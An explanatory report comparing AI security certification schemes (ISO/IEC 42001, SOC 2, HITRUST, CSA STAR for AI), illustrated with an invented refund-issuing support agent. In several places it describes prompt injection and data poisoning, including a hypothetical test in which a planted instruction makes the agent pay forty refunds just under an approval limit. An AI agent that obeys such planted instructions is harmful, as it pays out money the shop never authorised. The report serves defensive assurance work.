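# Security certification and assurance schemes for AI systems and how they compare

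## What does a security certificate for an AI system certify?

Companies use security certification to show outsiders that they protect their systems and data against attack and misuse. An assessor checks the company, or one of its products, against a published set of requirements and puts the result in writing, so that customers do not each have to send their own inspectors. Sellers of cloud storage and business software have long used such documents, and sellers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too.

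The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" in their official vocabulary for the field, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Almost anything can be assessed, including a product, a service, a person, an organisation or a claim. This breadth causes much of the confusion about AI certificates. The best-known ones concern the organisation that runs an AI system, but a buyer can easily think they certify the system itself.

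### A support agent and the three firms behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Suppose a vendor sells online shops a customer support agent that reads a shopper's account, answers the complaint and can issue a refund. The vendor did not train the language model that the agent uses. It sends each conversation to a model developer, whose model returns a reply or a request to use a tool. The vendor runs its own software and database on a cloud host's machines.

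| Firm | What it controls | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The agent's standing instructions, the tools it can use, the refund limit, the logs | How the model learned; the physical machines |
| Model developer | Training data, the model's weights, safety training, the release of new versions | Which accounts and payment tools the vendor connects to the model |
| Cloud host | Buildings, servers, networks, the separation of one customer's data from another's | What the vendor's software does on those servers |

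The shop also plays a part, since it decides which accounts the agent can access. No one in this arrangement controls the whole path from a shopper's message to a payment.

A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place, such as a rule, process or technical barrier. Ordinary security controls include passwords, encryption, software updates and reviews of who may open which files. These controls were not designed with the following four threats in mind.

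- Prompt injection is text planted in an AI system's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions: a shopper adds to a complaint a line ordering a refund of someone else's purchase, and the model, which receives orders and complaints as one stream of text, may act on it.
- Poisoned training data is material that an attacker slips into the text from which a model learns, for instance forum posts that train the model to treat a certain phrase as proof that a refund is due.
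- Theft of model weights means copying the learned numbers that make up a model, after which the thief can run it without the developer's safeguards and search it at leisure for inputs that would fool the vendor's agent.
- An agent misuses its tools when it does harm with access that it legitimately holds, as when the support agent misreads a complaint about one late parcel and refunds every order in the account.

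Weight theft is the most like an ordinary data breach of these, and encryption and access rules help against it. In the other cases, the wrong refund can still go out even when every login is valid and every program is up to date.

### Management, controls and behaviour

An assessor who visits the vendor can examine three quite different things.

A certificate can cover an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and review routines it uses to manage a kind of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is a management system standard. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, explains that the auditor assesses the management system. It adds that a newly formed company may be able to seek the certificate before its business is fully operational, if it can produce evidence of its policies, procedures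 and governance structures. On that reading, the vendor could hold a certificate for managing AI before its agent had answered any shoppers.

A certificate can also cover an individual control. The assessor starts from a control objective, a statement of what the control must achieve, such as "no refund above the limit goes out without a person's approval". The evidence consists of settings, documents and log samples.

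The last thing a certificate can certify is the behaviour of the product under test. ISO/IEC define testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure, and ISO's plain-language guide *Conformity assessment* gives the blood test as an example. For an AI agent, the most informative kind is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail.

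A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. In an invented example, a vendor's AI agent handles complaints and issues refunds. An auditor of the management system finds that the vendor has listed prompt injection as a risk, made a manager responsible for it, and chosen to rely on a rule that staff must approve any refund above 100 dollars. An assessor of controls samples a year of refunds above 100 dollars and finds an approval for each one. Both reports are favourable and accurate. A tester then plants an instruction in a complaint, and the agent pays out forty refunds of 99 dollars each. The managers had followed their process and the rule worked as described, but it did not cover repeated smaller refunds, and only the test revealed this.

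The inference also fails in the other direction. The agent may withstand a week of attacks because the developer's current model happens to resist them, even though nobody at the vendor would notice if the developer replaced that model a month later. The AIQI Consortium concedes that no widely adopted standard fully covers keeping a model's performance consistent when a firm retrains it or changes the underlying technology.

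The certification industry accepts that certifying an organisation's management system does not certify its products. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) on the general standard for quality management, says that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products". It adds that certification should give confidence that the organisation can consistently supply what its customers require, but does not imply that the product itself is certified. According to IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019), a broader document on management systems replaced the joint statement.

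The rules for certificates impose the same limit on firms. An accreditation body's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) restates those rules as questions. One is whether the certifier forbids its clients to use the mark on a product or to refer to the certificate in a way that implies a certified product or service. A vendor that advertised a "certified AI agent" based on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would break that rule.

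### Who makes the statement

Assurance also differs by who does the assessment. ISO/IEC distinguish assessment by the provider, by someone with a user's interest in the object being assessed, such as a purchaser, and by an independent body with no such interest. Work by a consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as the provider's own.

In a self-assessment, an organisation publishes answers about its own controls without an outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public registry of such answers, described in *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The lower level of its AI scheme relies on a questionnaire the vendor fills in, and the upper level adds third-party assurance. Self-assessment is weak evidence because the vendor is judging its own work. Publishing the answers adds some value, because customers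 can hold the vendor to them and informed outsiders can dispute them.

A certificate states that a firm meets set requirements. The issuer is either the owner of the scheme or a certification body, which is a company that audits organisations against a standard. The certificate is a short document that identifies the firm, the standard, the dates and what the audit covered, but it leaves out most of what the auditors saw.

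Attestation gives the reader more information than a certificate does. An accountant signs an opinion on an organisation's description of its controls and issues it in a detailed report. Software companies usually use the SOC 2 report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, such a report contains the description of the system, a statement by the managers that the description is fair and the controls are suitable, and the accountant's opinion on both. Some reports also list the accountant's tests and the result of each. A table on the U.S. Department of Labor's website (2022) lists the intended readers as the organisation's managers, its customers, its business partners and other specified parties. A shop that obtains a vendor's report with test results can look up how the refund limit performed, if the vendor included that limit in its description.

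The word "attestation" can mislead because ISO and IEC use it more broadly, for any statement that requirements have been shown to be met, which makes certification one kind of attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page from a European cloud initiative, reprints that definition with a warning that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A shop that loses money through the agent therefore has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

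### From the standard to the certified firm

ISO writes standards but says that no organisation "can be certified by ISO" and that nobody may use the ISO logo in connection with certification. Certification involves several other parties between ISO and the firm that displays the certificate.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts many products. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* names Schellman Compliance as the certification body that audited the company. Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which means that ANAB formally recognises it as competent and impartial. ANAB belongs to an international association whose members recognise one another's accreditations, so a buyer in another member country can accept Schellman's certificate without a fresh audit. That association was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) until a merged body, Global Accreditation Cooperation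 Incorporated, took over its work on 1 January 2026. Existing accreditations remain valid during the changeover, according to *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) by UKAS, Britain's accreditation body.

Certifiers have to follow standards of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to everyone who certifies management systems. A newer standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (summarised by iTeh Standards), adds rules for those who certify AI management systems, including how long an audit should take and a template for the certificate. Accreditation bodies assess certifiers against this newer standard.

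Accreditation is not compulsory. ISO notes that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, and advises buyers to confirm an accredited certificate in the IAF's CertSearch database or with the bodies concerned. By ISO/IEC's definition, an accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts, the owner of a scheme or acceptance in the market, so "accredited" means less than it may appear to. The owner of a scheme may also carry out the assessments itself. Buyers therefore need to find out who recognised the assessor, particularly for new AI schemes.

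Attestation follows a separate path. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes criteria, and an accountant signs the opinion.

### Scope

Scope means the products, sites, models and processes that an assessment covers. The AIQI Consortium confirms that a single department of a larger company can count as the "organisation" for ISO/IEC 42001, so the scope can be very narrow. The certifier must state the scope on the certificate by type of activity, product and service, in terms that do not mislead. The certified firm may not suggest that the certificate covers more. Both rules appear in the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*. Auditors sample within the scope. If a firm runs the same activity at many sites under one central system, they may visit a representative number of them.

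Scope matters even more when several firms supply parts of one product. AWS warns customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", because its certificate covers only its own management of AI for a listed set of services. A host's certificate may make it easier for a vendor to earn its own, but it does not cover the vendor's software on the host's servers. Suppose the cloud host's certificate covers its data services, the model developer's covers its research offices, and the vendor's covers the department that writes the agent's instructions. All three certificates are valid, but none covers the program that sends out the shop's refunds, because a different team at the vendor maintains it.

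### Dates, suspension and expiry

Every assessment also has limits in time. Accountants offer two types of SOC report. A Type 1 report does not assess whether the controls operated effectively. According to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a Type 2 report gives assurance that the controls worked throughout a period, commonly twelve months but sometimes as few as six or as many as eighteen. The article suggests that anyone who receives a Type 1 report should ask why the audited firm chose it. In the case of the support agent, the shop would learn from a Type 1 report that the vendor had designed a refund limit and put it in place, but would need a Type 2 report to learn whether the limit held on busy days in December.

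Even a Type 2 report, the stronger type, covers only a past period. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, published a Type 2 report for the period from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. A customer reading it in June 2025 would have seen how the controls stood at least eight months earlier.

A management system certificate covers a future period, subject to audits during that period. Under the rules in the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, the certifier normally audits on a three-year cycle, with a two-stage initial audit, a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, and a full recertification audit in the third year before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits cover only representative areas of the system. If recertification is not complete by the expiry date, the certifier can restore the certificate within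 six months once the outstanding work is done. After that, the firm must repeat at least the second stage of the initial audit.

A firm can hold a valid certificate while it still has minor failures to meet the standard. According to *Understanding the status of your certification*, the British certification body BSI requires a firm to resolve every major failure before it grants a certificate, but asks only for an acceptable plan for minor ones. BSI may suspend a certificate when the management system fails persistently or seriously, when the firm refuses an audit that is due, or when the firm requests it. The certificate is temporarily invalid during suspension, and if the firm does not fix the problem in the time allowed, BSI withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope. A buyer with an old copy will not see these changes, but the certifier must disclose a certificate's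 current status to anyone who asks.

The model developer could replace the model behind the support agent several times between yearly audits, and whether the vendor must report this to its certifier is a matter of judgement. A certified firm has to tell its certifier without delay about matters that could affect its ability to meet the standard. The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* gives as examples a change of owner, key staff, sites or scope, and major changes to the management system and processes. It does not list a new version of another company's model.

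## What do ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and HITRUST assessments cover when a product contains AI?

Software companies showed buyers ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and HITRUST certificates long before they added AI to their products, and the people who designed those schemes had passwords, servers and databases in mind. The schemes' owners have adapted to AI at different speeds. ISO and IEC wrote a separate standard for managing AI. HITRUST, an American company that runs its own certification scheme, wrote AI requirements to go with its existing assessments. The AICPA, which sets the criteria for SOC 2, had published only drafts by November 2026.

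### ISO/IEC 27001: the security of information

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A firm seeking certification sets the scope, then lists the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. It gives each risk an owner, estimates how likely and how serious it is, and decides whether to accept it or choose controls to reduce it.

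The firm records those choices in a document called the statement of applicability. An annex to the 2022 edition of the standard lists 93 controls, from background checks on staff to backups, and the firm must consider each one. It includes the controls its risks call for, gives a reason for any it leaves out, and can add its own. The statement would be very useful to a buyer because it shows what the firm claims to have in place. However, the buyer normally receives only the certificate, which identifies the version of the statement but does not reproduce it. The firm may share the statement on request or decline to.

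In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditor reads these same papers and judges whether the firm is ready for the second stage. There, the auditor interviews staff and examines samples of records to find out whether the firm does what it has written down. At the support agent's vendor, the auditor might pick ten people who left last year and check when the firm closed their accounts. The yearly surveillance audits repeat parts of this work.

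None of the 93 controls in the annex is specific to AI, but many still help protect AI systems. Access rules and encryption protect a model's weights as they do other valuable files, and other controls cover suppliers, logging and the security testing of new software. If a vendor lists prompt injection as a risk and designs a control against it, the auditor will ask to see that control operating. But a vendor that has never heard of prompt injection can get the same certificate. An auditor who notices the gap in the risk assessment may object, but ISO/IEC 27001 contains no list of AI threats to support the objection.

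### ISO/IEC 42001: the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same structure to AI. According to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026), an auditor's guide to the two schemes, the standard has seven clauses of requirements that follow the pattern of ISO's other management standards, an annex of 38 controls under nine themes, and further annexes with guidance, objectives and use cases. The themes include policies, data, the life cycle of an AI system, and relations with suppliers and customers. As before, the firm assesses its risks, selects controls and writes a statement of applicability, and the audits follow the same cycle.

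The main novelty is the AI system impact assessment, in which the firm has to consider how its AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 starts instead from harm to the firm's information. The support agent's vendor might ask whether shoppers who write poor English are less likely to get refunds they are owed, and what happens to shoppers the agent wrongly treats as fraudsters. The vendor documents the answers and uses them in its risk assessment. The standard doesn't define how much harm is acceptable, so the vendor sets its own criteria, and the auditor checks that it has set and followed them.

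Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for the certificate. The model developer, the vendor and the shop could each hold one for very different work. The developer's might be based on how it manages training data and releases new models, and the shop's on a policy that tells staff when to overrule the agent. Colby calls the standard relatively high-level and centred on the organisation, and notes that it does not divide its controls among the roles in a supply chain. The Cloud Security Alliance also describes the standard's control objectives as high-level. One route to the upper level of the Alliance's STAR for AI scheme requires the certificate. Holding the certificate does not by itself establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

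### Why nobody has to attack the model

A firm can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone testing its model by attacking it. Control A.6.2.4 in the standard's annex covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The firm must define and document its measures for this and specify criteria for their use. The control does not prescribe particular tests or a passing score, or mention attacks.

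The support agent's vendor could meet it by having an engineer run each new version on 500 old complaints before release and compare its refunds with the ones that staff approved at the time. If at least 95 per cent agree, the new version goes live. The auditor reads the procedure, picks three releases from the past year and finds a record for each, with scores of 95, 96 and 97 per cent. The auditor also finds a record of a version that the vendor held back because it scored 91 per cent, and counts this in the vendor's favour, since it suggests that people take the procedure seriously. However, all 500 complaints came from honest shoppers, so nobody has yet tested the agent with a planted instruction.

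An auditor doesn't have to accept this. If the vendor's own risk assessment lists prompt injection among the most serious risks, the auditor can ask how a test on honest complaints addresses it, and can record a failure to meet the standard if the vendor has no answer. A vendor that names adversarial testing as one of its measures will have to show auditors the records. There is also a reasonable case for leaving attacks out of a standard that committees revise only every few years, because attackers change their methods much faster. Even so, the depth of testing depends on the vendor's choices and the auditor's persistence, and a reader can't learn about either from the certificate.

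ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers of AI management systems to use people who are competent in AI as well as in auditing, which should at least improve the questions they ask. An auditor who understands prompt injection is more likely to notice what is missing from those 500 complaints, but certifiers still don't have to run the model.

### SOC 2: the vendor describes, the accountant tests

SOC 2 grew out of SAS 70, an older AICPA reporting standard that the institute revamped about fifteen years ago, the auditor Eric Ratcliffe told Silver and Lazzarotti on *We Get Privacy*, a law firm's podcast. He said the reports are for vendors that handle customer data, typically in dealings between businesses. His own accounting firm hires a competitor to audit it every year.

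The accountant measures the vendor's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Security is the usual minimum, and the vendor decides which others to add, so a buyer comparing two SOC 2 reports has to check the categories first. Precisely (2026), a data company, announced that it had widened its existing SOC 2 audit to include privacy. Psympl (2026), which sells AI-based profiles of consumers' motives to financial firms, announced a Type 2 report on all five categories for the six months to the end of March 2026, with no reservations in the auditor's opinion. Psympl named the auditor, the period and the categories in its announcement, but mentioned no test of the AI that draws up the profiles.

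Within a category, each criterion states a result, for instance that the firm restricts access to its systems to people with permission, and management has a good deal of freedom in designing controls to achieve it. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics that a good control might have. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor's controls do not have to address every point, and that the vendor and the auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. One point of focus mentions penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, alongside internal audits and independent certification as ways for managers to check their controls. A vendor may therefore have a sound SOC 2 report without a penetration test, let alone one aimed at the language model.

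The scope of a SOC 2 report also depends on the vendor's promises. The auditor judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the vendor meets its "service commitments and system requirements", the AICPA's terms for what the vendor has promised customers and what the system must do to keep those promises. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, which announces a training session for auditors and their clients, lists when AI is relevant to these commitments as a question both groups now have to answer. If the support agent's vendor has promised to keep data confidential and the service running, but has promised nothing about resisting planted instructions, the report may cover little of the agent's behaviour.

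Letting vendors choose their own controls has advantages. A company of twelve people does not need the controls of a bank, and a vendor can add a safeguard against a new attack without waiting for a committee. Baker Tilly considers the existing criteria suitable for addressing AI risks because they rest on a widely used internal control framework that already includes risk assessment. The criteria can accommodate AI, but each vendor decides which AI controls to include. SOC 2 has no AI baseline, meaning a set of AI controls that an auditor could expect to find in every report on an AI product.

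### Two clean reports on two support agents

The table shows two invented vendors of support agents. Both have a clean Type 2 report on security for the same twelve months.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to customers | Unauthorised people cannot reach shoppers' data | The same, and the agent refuses refunds that the shop's rules forbid |
| Controls in the description | Staff log in with a password and a code; a manager approves changes to the agent's instructions | The same, and a monthly test with planted instructions |
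| What the auditor does | Inspects the login settings; samples 25 changes for approval | The same, and reads six of the twelve monthly test reports |
| What the auditor finds | No exceptions | One monthly test took place three weeks late |

Vendor B's report contains far more evidence about the agent, but a hasty reader may prefer vendor A's because it lists no exceptions. An auditor can record an exception and still give a clean opinion if the vendor meets the criteria overall. Vendor A hid nothing. It described two controls, and both worked. Vendor B's auditor read the vendor's test reports but did not attack the agent, so the shop still has to ask who ran the tests and how hard they tried to break the agent.

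When several firms supply one product, the vendor's SOC 2 report may not cover all the controls the product depends on. The vendor may leave a supplier's controls out of the audit, which accountants call the carve-out method. The report then names the kinds of controls the vendor assumes the supplier has. If the vendor carves out the model developer, the accountant will not have examined how the developer guards its training data against poisoning. The report may also list controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's own controls to work. For example, a shop might be responsible for limiting which accounts the agent can open, and if it misses this requirement, the vendor's clean report will be of little help.

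All of this assumes that the accountant did the work properly, and the AICPA does not take that for granted. According to the Journal of Accountancy, its staff planned to follow up more closely, from June 2026, on peer reviews at firms with SOC 2 practices.

### The AICPA's drafts on AI

The AICPA has published a good deal about AI but has not added it to the criteria in force. In 2022 it revised the points of focus to take account of new technological threats but left the 2017 criteria themselves unchanged (EY, 2022). In 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada issued a report that defined assurance over AI systems and identified opportunities for accountants to provide it, according to NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025). The report did not give auditors criteria to apply. Tevora (2026), a security consultancy, confirmed that the 2017 criteria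 with the 2022 points of focus were still the published version in August 2026.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would reorganise the criteria, merge overlapping ones and drop those no longer needed. The draft also adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. Two of the four threats to the support agent, prompt injection and poisoned data, would then be named in the SOC 2 documents. KPMG expects the new criteria to apply specifically to SOC 2 and to SOC 3, a shorter report for the general public.

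The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier. If a vendor adopts the criteria only when required and its next twelve-month period begins then, its customers will not see the resulting Type 2 report until 2029.

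The draft also seems unlikely to create an AI baseline. Umesh describes the AI material as points of focus, and today a vendor may leave a point of focus unaddressed if its controls satisfy the criterion by other means. If the AICPA keeps that rule, auditors will have prompt manipulation on their list of things to consider, and vendors of AI agents will find it harder to explain why their system descriptions omit it. But a vendor could still satisfy the criteria without a test in which someone plants an instruction.

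A second draft, from November 2026, could matter nearly as much. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA wants to update the rules for how a vendor describes its system in a SOC 2 report. These rules directly affect AI products because the accountant tests the controls in the description, so a vendor that says little about its agent will get little testing of it. The AICPA also partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in October 2026 on a certification for AI systems and agents, separate from SOC 2, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

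### HITRUST: a fixed list of AI requirements

HITRUST gives the firm much less room to choose its own controls. It maintains a catalogue of requirements, the HITRUST CSF, and offers three assessments. The e1 covers basic security practices, the i1 covers more, and the r2 is the most demanding, with requirements that vary with the firm's risks. e1 and i1 certificates last one year, and r2 certificates last two, with a check in between. HITRUST (2024) presented its AI security assessment as an addition to these. Firms can add the ai1 to an e1 or i1, and the ai2 to an r2. An outside assessor validates the firm's answers, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate.

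The addition consists of up to 44 requirements. HITRUST selected them from nearly two dozen sources, including publications by ISO, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and OWASP, a non-profit group for software security. It left out recommendations that were unrelated to the security of AI systems in operation and those that applied to people who only use AI. It also left out safeguards against ordinary threats, such as source code leaking from a badly configured store, because the underlying e1, i1 or r2 assessment deals with those threats.

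How many of the 44 apply to a firm depends on its system. SISA, a security company that helps clients through the process, names the type of AI model and the sensitivity of the data as factors. HITRUST accepts generative AI, predictive models and older systems that follow hand-written rules, and questions about poisoned training data would make little sense for a rule-based system. The assessment covers the model, the platform it runs on and any specialised computing equipment, as well as the IT that a HITRUST assessment normally examines.

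HITRUST's pages differ on whether a firm can hold the AI certificate by itself. The 2024 announcement ties it to an e1, i1 or r2 assessment, whereas an undated introduction also lists it as a standalone certification. This matters to buyers because HITRUST left ordinary threats to the underlying assessment, so a firm with only the AI certificate would still need to show customers that it updates its software and controls who can log in.

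Two of HITRUST's requirements go well beyond the ISO standards and SOC 2. The first is threat modelling, in which the firm must evaluate the AI system's exposure to AI security threats it has already identified and establish which countermeasures are in place. The second, which appears in HITRUST's list of contents for the specification, deals with security evaluations "such as AI red teaming". The support agent's vendor would have to consider planted instructions and then evaluate its defences, so it would have a better chance of discovering the trick behind the forty refunds of 99 dollars before a shopper did. However, "such as" leaves room for other kinds of evaluation. The assessor looks for evidence that the firm carried one out, so the quality of the evaluation depends largely on the people the firm chose to do it.

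### How HITRUST scores a requirement

ISO auditors record whether a firm meets a requirement, whereas HITRUST assessors score it. In an r2 assessment, they rate each requirement on up to five levels of maturity. Having a policy counts for 15 per cent of the score, having a procedure for 20 per cent, implementation for 40 per cent, measuring how well the control works for 10 per cent, and using those measurements to manage it for 15 per cent.

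A vendor with two AI agents might have a complete policy and procedure for threat modelling but have applied them to only one agent, and it might not measure the results at all. If the assessor rates implementation at 50 per cent, the score is

0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.40 × 50 = 55.

Of those 55 points, 35 come from documents. The e1 and i1 count only implementation, and the same vendor would score 50 on them. For certification, HITRUST averages scores across a group of requirements, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. According to SISA, the firm records the gaps, works on them with its advisers and starts corrective action plans before the material goes to HITRUST. A buyer would need the full report to look for the red teaming score, because the certificate shows only that the firm scored well enough overall.

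According to its specification, the HITRUST certification concentrates on security and leaves out the risks that arise when a firm's employees simply use AI in their work. HITRUST's sales page, *Robust AI System Security Assurance*, nevertheless addresses organisations that are "adopting or bringing AI systems to market". A certified firm still has to deal with privacy, ethics and transparency by other means. HITRUST offers a separate AI risk management assessment with 51 controls for broader questions of risk, but it does not lead to a certificate, according to an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website.

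### HITRUST's breach figures

HITRUST is unusual in publishing how often its certified customers suffer breaches. It reported breaches in 0.64 per cent of certified environments over 2022 and 2023 combined, and in 0.59 per cent in 2024. It advertises the 2024 figure as 99.41 per cent breach-free. An "environment" is the set of systems within a certificate's scope, so a breach elsewhere in the same company does not count.

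These low breach rates do not show that certification made the firms safer. HITRUST relies on its customers to report breaches, and some breaches go unnoticed for months. Firms that can afford a demanding assessment probably already had better security than average. The percentages also come without a fair comparison, which would need similar uncertified firms judged over the same period and by the same definition of a breach.

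The figures are even less informative about AI, because they cover all of HITRUST's certificates, most of which concern ordinary IT, and HITRUST introduced its AI assessment only towards the end of 2024. It is also unclear whether such statistics would include a case where an agent pays out refunds because of a planted instruction, since no one has broken into a system and data may not have leaked.

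## How does the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme work?

In the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme, a vendor first publishes its own answers to a standard questionnaire and can choose to add outside checks later. By contrast, a buyer who wants to know how a HITRUST-certified firm scored on red teaming has to ask the firm for its full report.

The Alliance developed this method for cloud services. In the original programme, STAR, a cloud company answers questions about its controls and the Alliance posts the answers in a public registry. The registry dates from 2013, according to the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Scytale AI* (2021). The questions follow the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of control objectives for cloud computing, and a company that wants outside assurance can have an auditor assess it against the same catalogue. The registry held more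 than 4,000 assessments in June 2025, according to *Valid-AI-ted*, by the Alliance's chief executive (Reavis, 2025). STAR for AI followed in October 2025, with its own catalogue and questionnaire.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the Alliance's catalogue of control objectives for AI. Version 1.1 has 247 objectives in 18 domains, four objectives more than the 2025 version, according to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. The AICM contains the entire cloud matrix, which supplies 17 of the domains, one of them renamed. The eighteenth domain, Model Security, is new.

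Only 13 of the 247 objectives fall under Model Security. They cover the training pipeline, scans of model files, documentation, attacks on the model and defences against them, signatures and integrity checks, monitoring, failures, openly released models and safe file formats. The Alliance put other AI objectives into the older domains. For example, the application security domain requires a firm to filter a model's inputs and outputs and set boundaries for AI agents, and the logging domain requires it to record the model's inputs and outputs. Many of the remaining objectives concern data centres, staff, encryption keys and business continuity, so a vendor that has passed an ISO/IEC 27001 audit will find much of the catalogue familiar. The Alliance also plans an annex on catastrophic risk.

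The matrix is free to download as a spreadsheet. For each objective, it lists the type of control, the relevant part of the system and stage of the model's life, the threats, and the firms responsible. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles.

| Role | What the firm does | In the support agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The model developer |
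| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs them | Nobody, unless the vendor rents such a platform |
| Application provider | Builds a product that uses a model | The vendor |
| AI customer | Uses the product | The shop |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure | The cloud host |

Colby pointed out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not divide its controls this way. The roles are useful because most failures of the support agent would involve more than one firm. If a planted instruction gets through, the shop will want to know whether the developer or the vendor was supposed to stop it. Often both were, because several roles can share an objective, but each role then has separate guidance on its part of the work.

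### One control from objective to audit

Model Integrity Checks, the eighth objective in the Model Security domain, requires a firm to "calculate and compare checksums using cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints", which are saved copies of the model, to detect unauthorised changes. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and someone who changes a few of them may change how the model behaves without anyone noticing. A cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short string that a program computes from a file. If even one number in the file changes, the program will produce a different string. The firm has to run this check at least once a year, depending on the risk, or after the model changes hands.

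Firms use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ)* to report how they meet the matrix. The AI-CAIQ converts the objectives into yes-or-no questions, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A similar question on integrity checks might be whether the firm compares the hashes of its models every year. The firm justifies its answers and provides evidence for them in another section.

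The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises model developers on how to meet an objective. The guidelines begin with advice for all providers, then add advice specific to model providers. For example, they advise every provider to hire independent assessors with AI expertise, keep them separate from the teams that build the system, and include adversarial testing where it applies. To check a model's integrity, a developer might compute a hash when it finishes training and store it where the engineers who handle the model cannot change it. Its servers would then recompute the hash each time they load the model file.

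The auditor has a separate document, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), with seven steps for this objective:

1. Examine the written process for producing the hashes.
2. Verify that the firm uses strong algorithms.
3. Assess who can reach the stored hashes and how the firm backs them up.
4. Review the procedure for comparing models with their baseline hashes at least once a year.
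5. Examine how the firm sends hashes securely to the companies that use its models.
6. Verify that the firm has documented a baseline for every version it has released.
7. Confirm that it checks a model after every transfer.

An auditor who follows these steps can find real faults. The developer may have stored hashes for only eight of nine released versions, or an engineer may be able to change both a model and its hash, which would let an intruder with that engineer's login do the same. But none of the steps requires the auditor to compute a hash. Computing hashes for one or two models would provide stronger evidence than reading the procedure, and it would not take long.

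Even a perfect audit of this control gives limited assurance. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer recorded the baseline. If an attacker poisoned the training data before then, the poisoned model will still match. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, it records a new baseline and the check passes again, although the support agent may behave differently. The vendor can't run the check because it sends conversations to the developer's servers and never receives the file.

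Other objectives in the domain come closer to testing how a model behaves. For Adversarial Attack Analysis, the auditor verifies that the developer has assessed and ranked the threats to each of its models, including prompt injection and data poisoning, and simulates the most serious ones in red team exercises. The auditor also assesses how the developer passes its findings on to firms that build on the model, such as the support agent's vendor, which would badly need them. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the SOC 2 criteria now in force go this far. However, the auditor only reviews the developer's simulated attacks and does not carry out any. The audit steps don't specify how many attacks are enough or how many may succeed, and the Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, so two audits of similar developers could differ a good deal in depth.

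The guidelines also have some flaws. In the document for model providers, the steps on safe file formats open with a statement that they focus on the duties of the orchestrated service provider. They then describe the purpose of each step but not what the auditor should examine. An auditor of a model developer would have to work out their own procedure for that objective.

### Level 1: the vendor answers 320 questions

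A firm enters the programme at Level 1 by submitting a completed AI-CAIQ, and the Alliance publishes the answers in the registry. No auditor takes part. The current questionnaire has 320 questions for the 247 objectives, so some objectives have more than one question.

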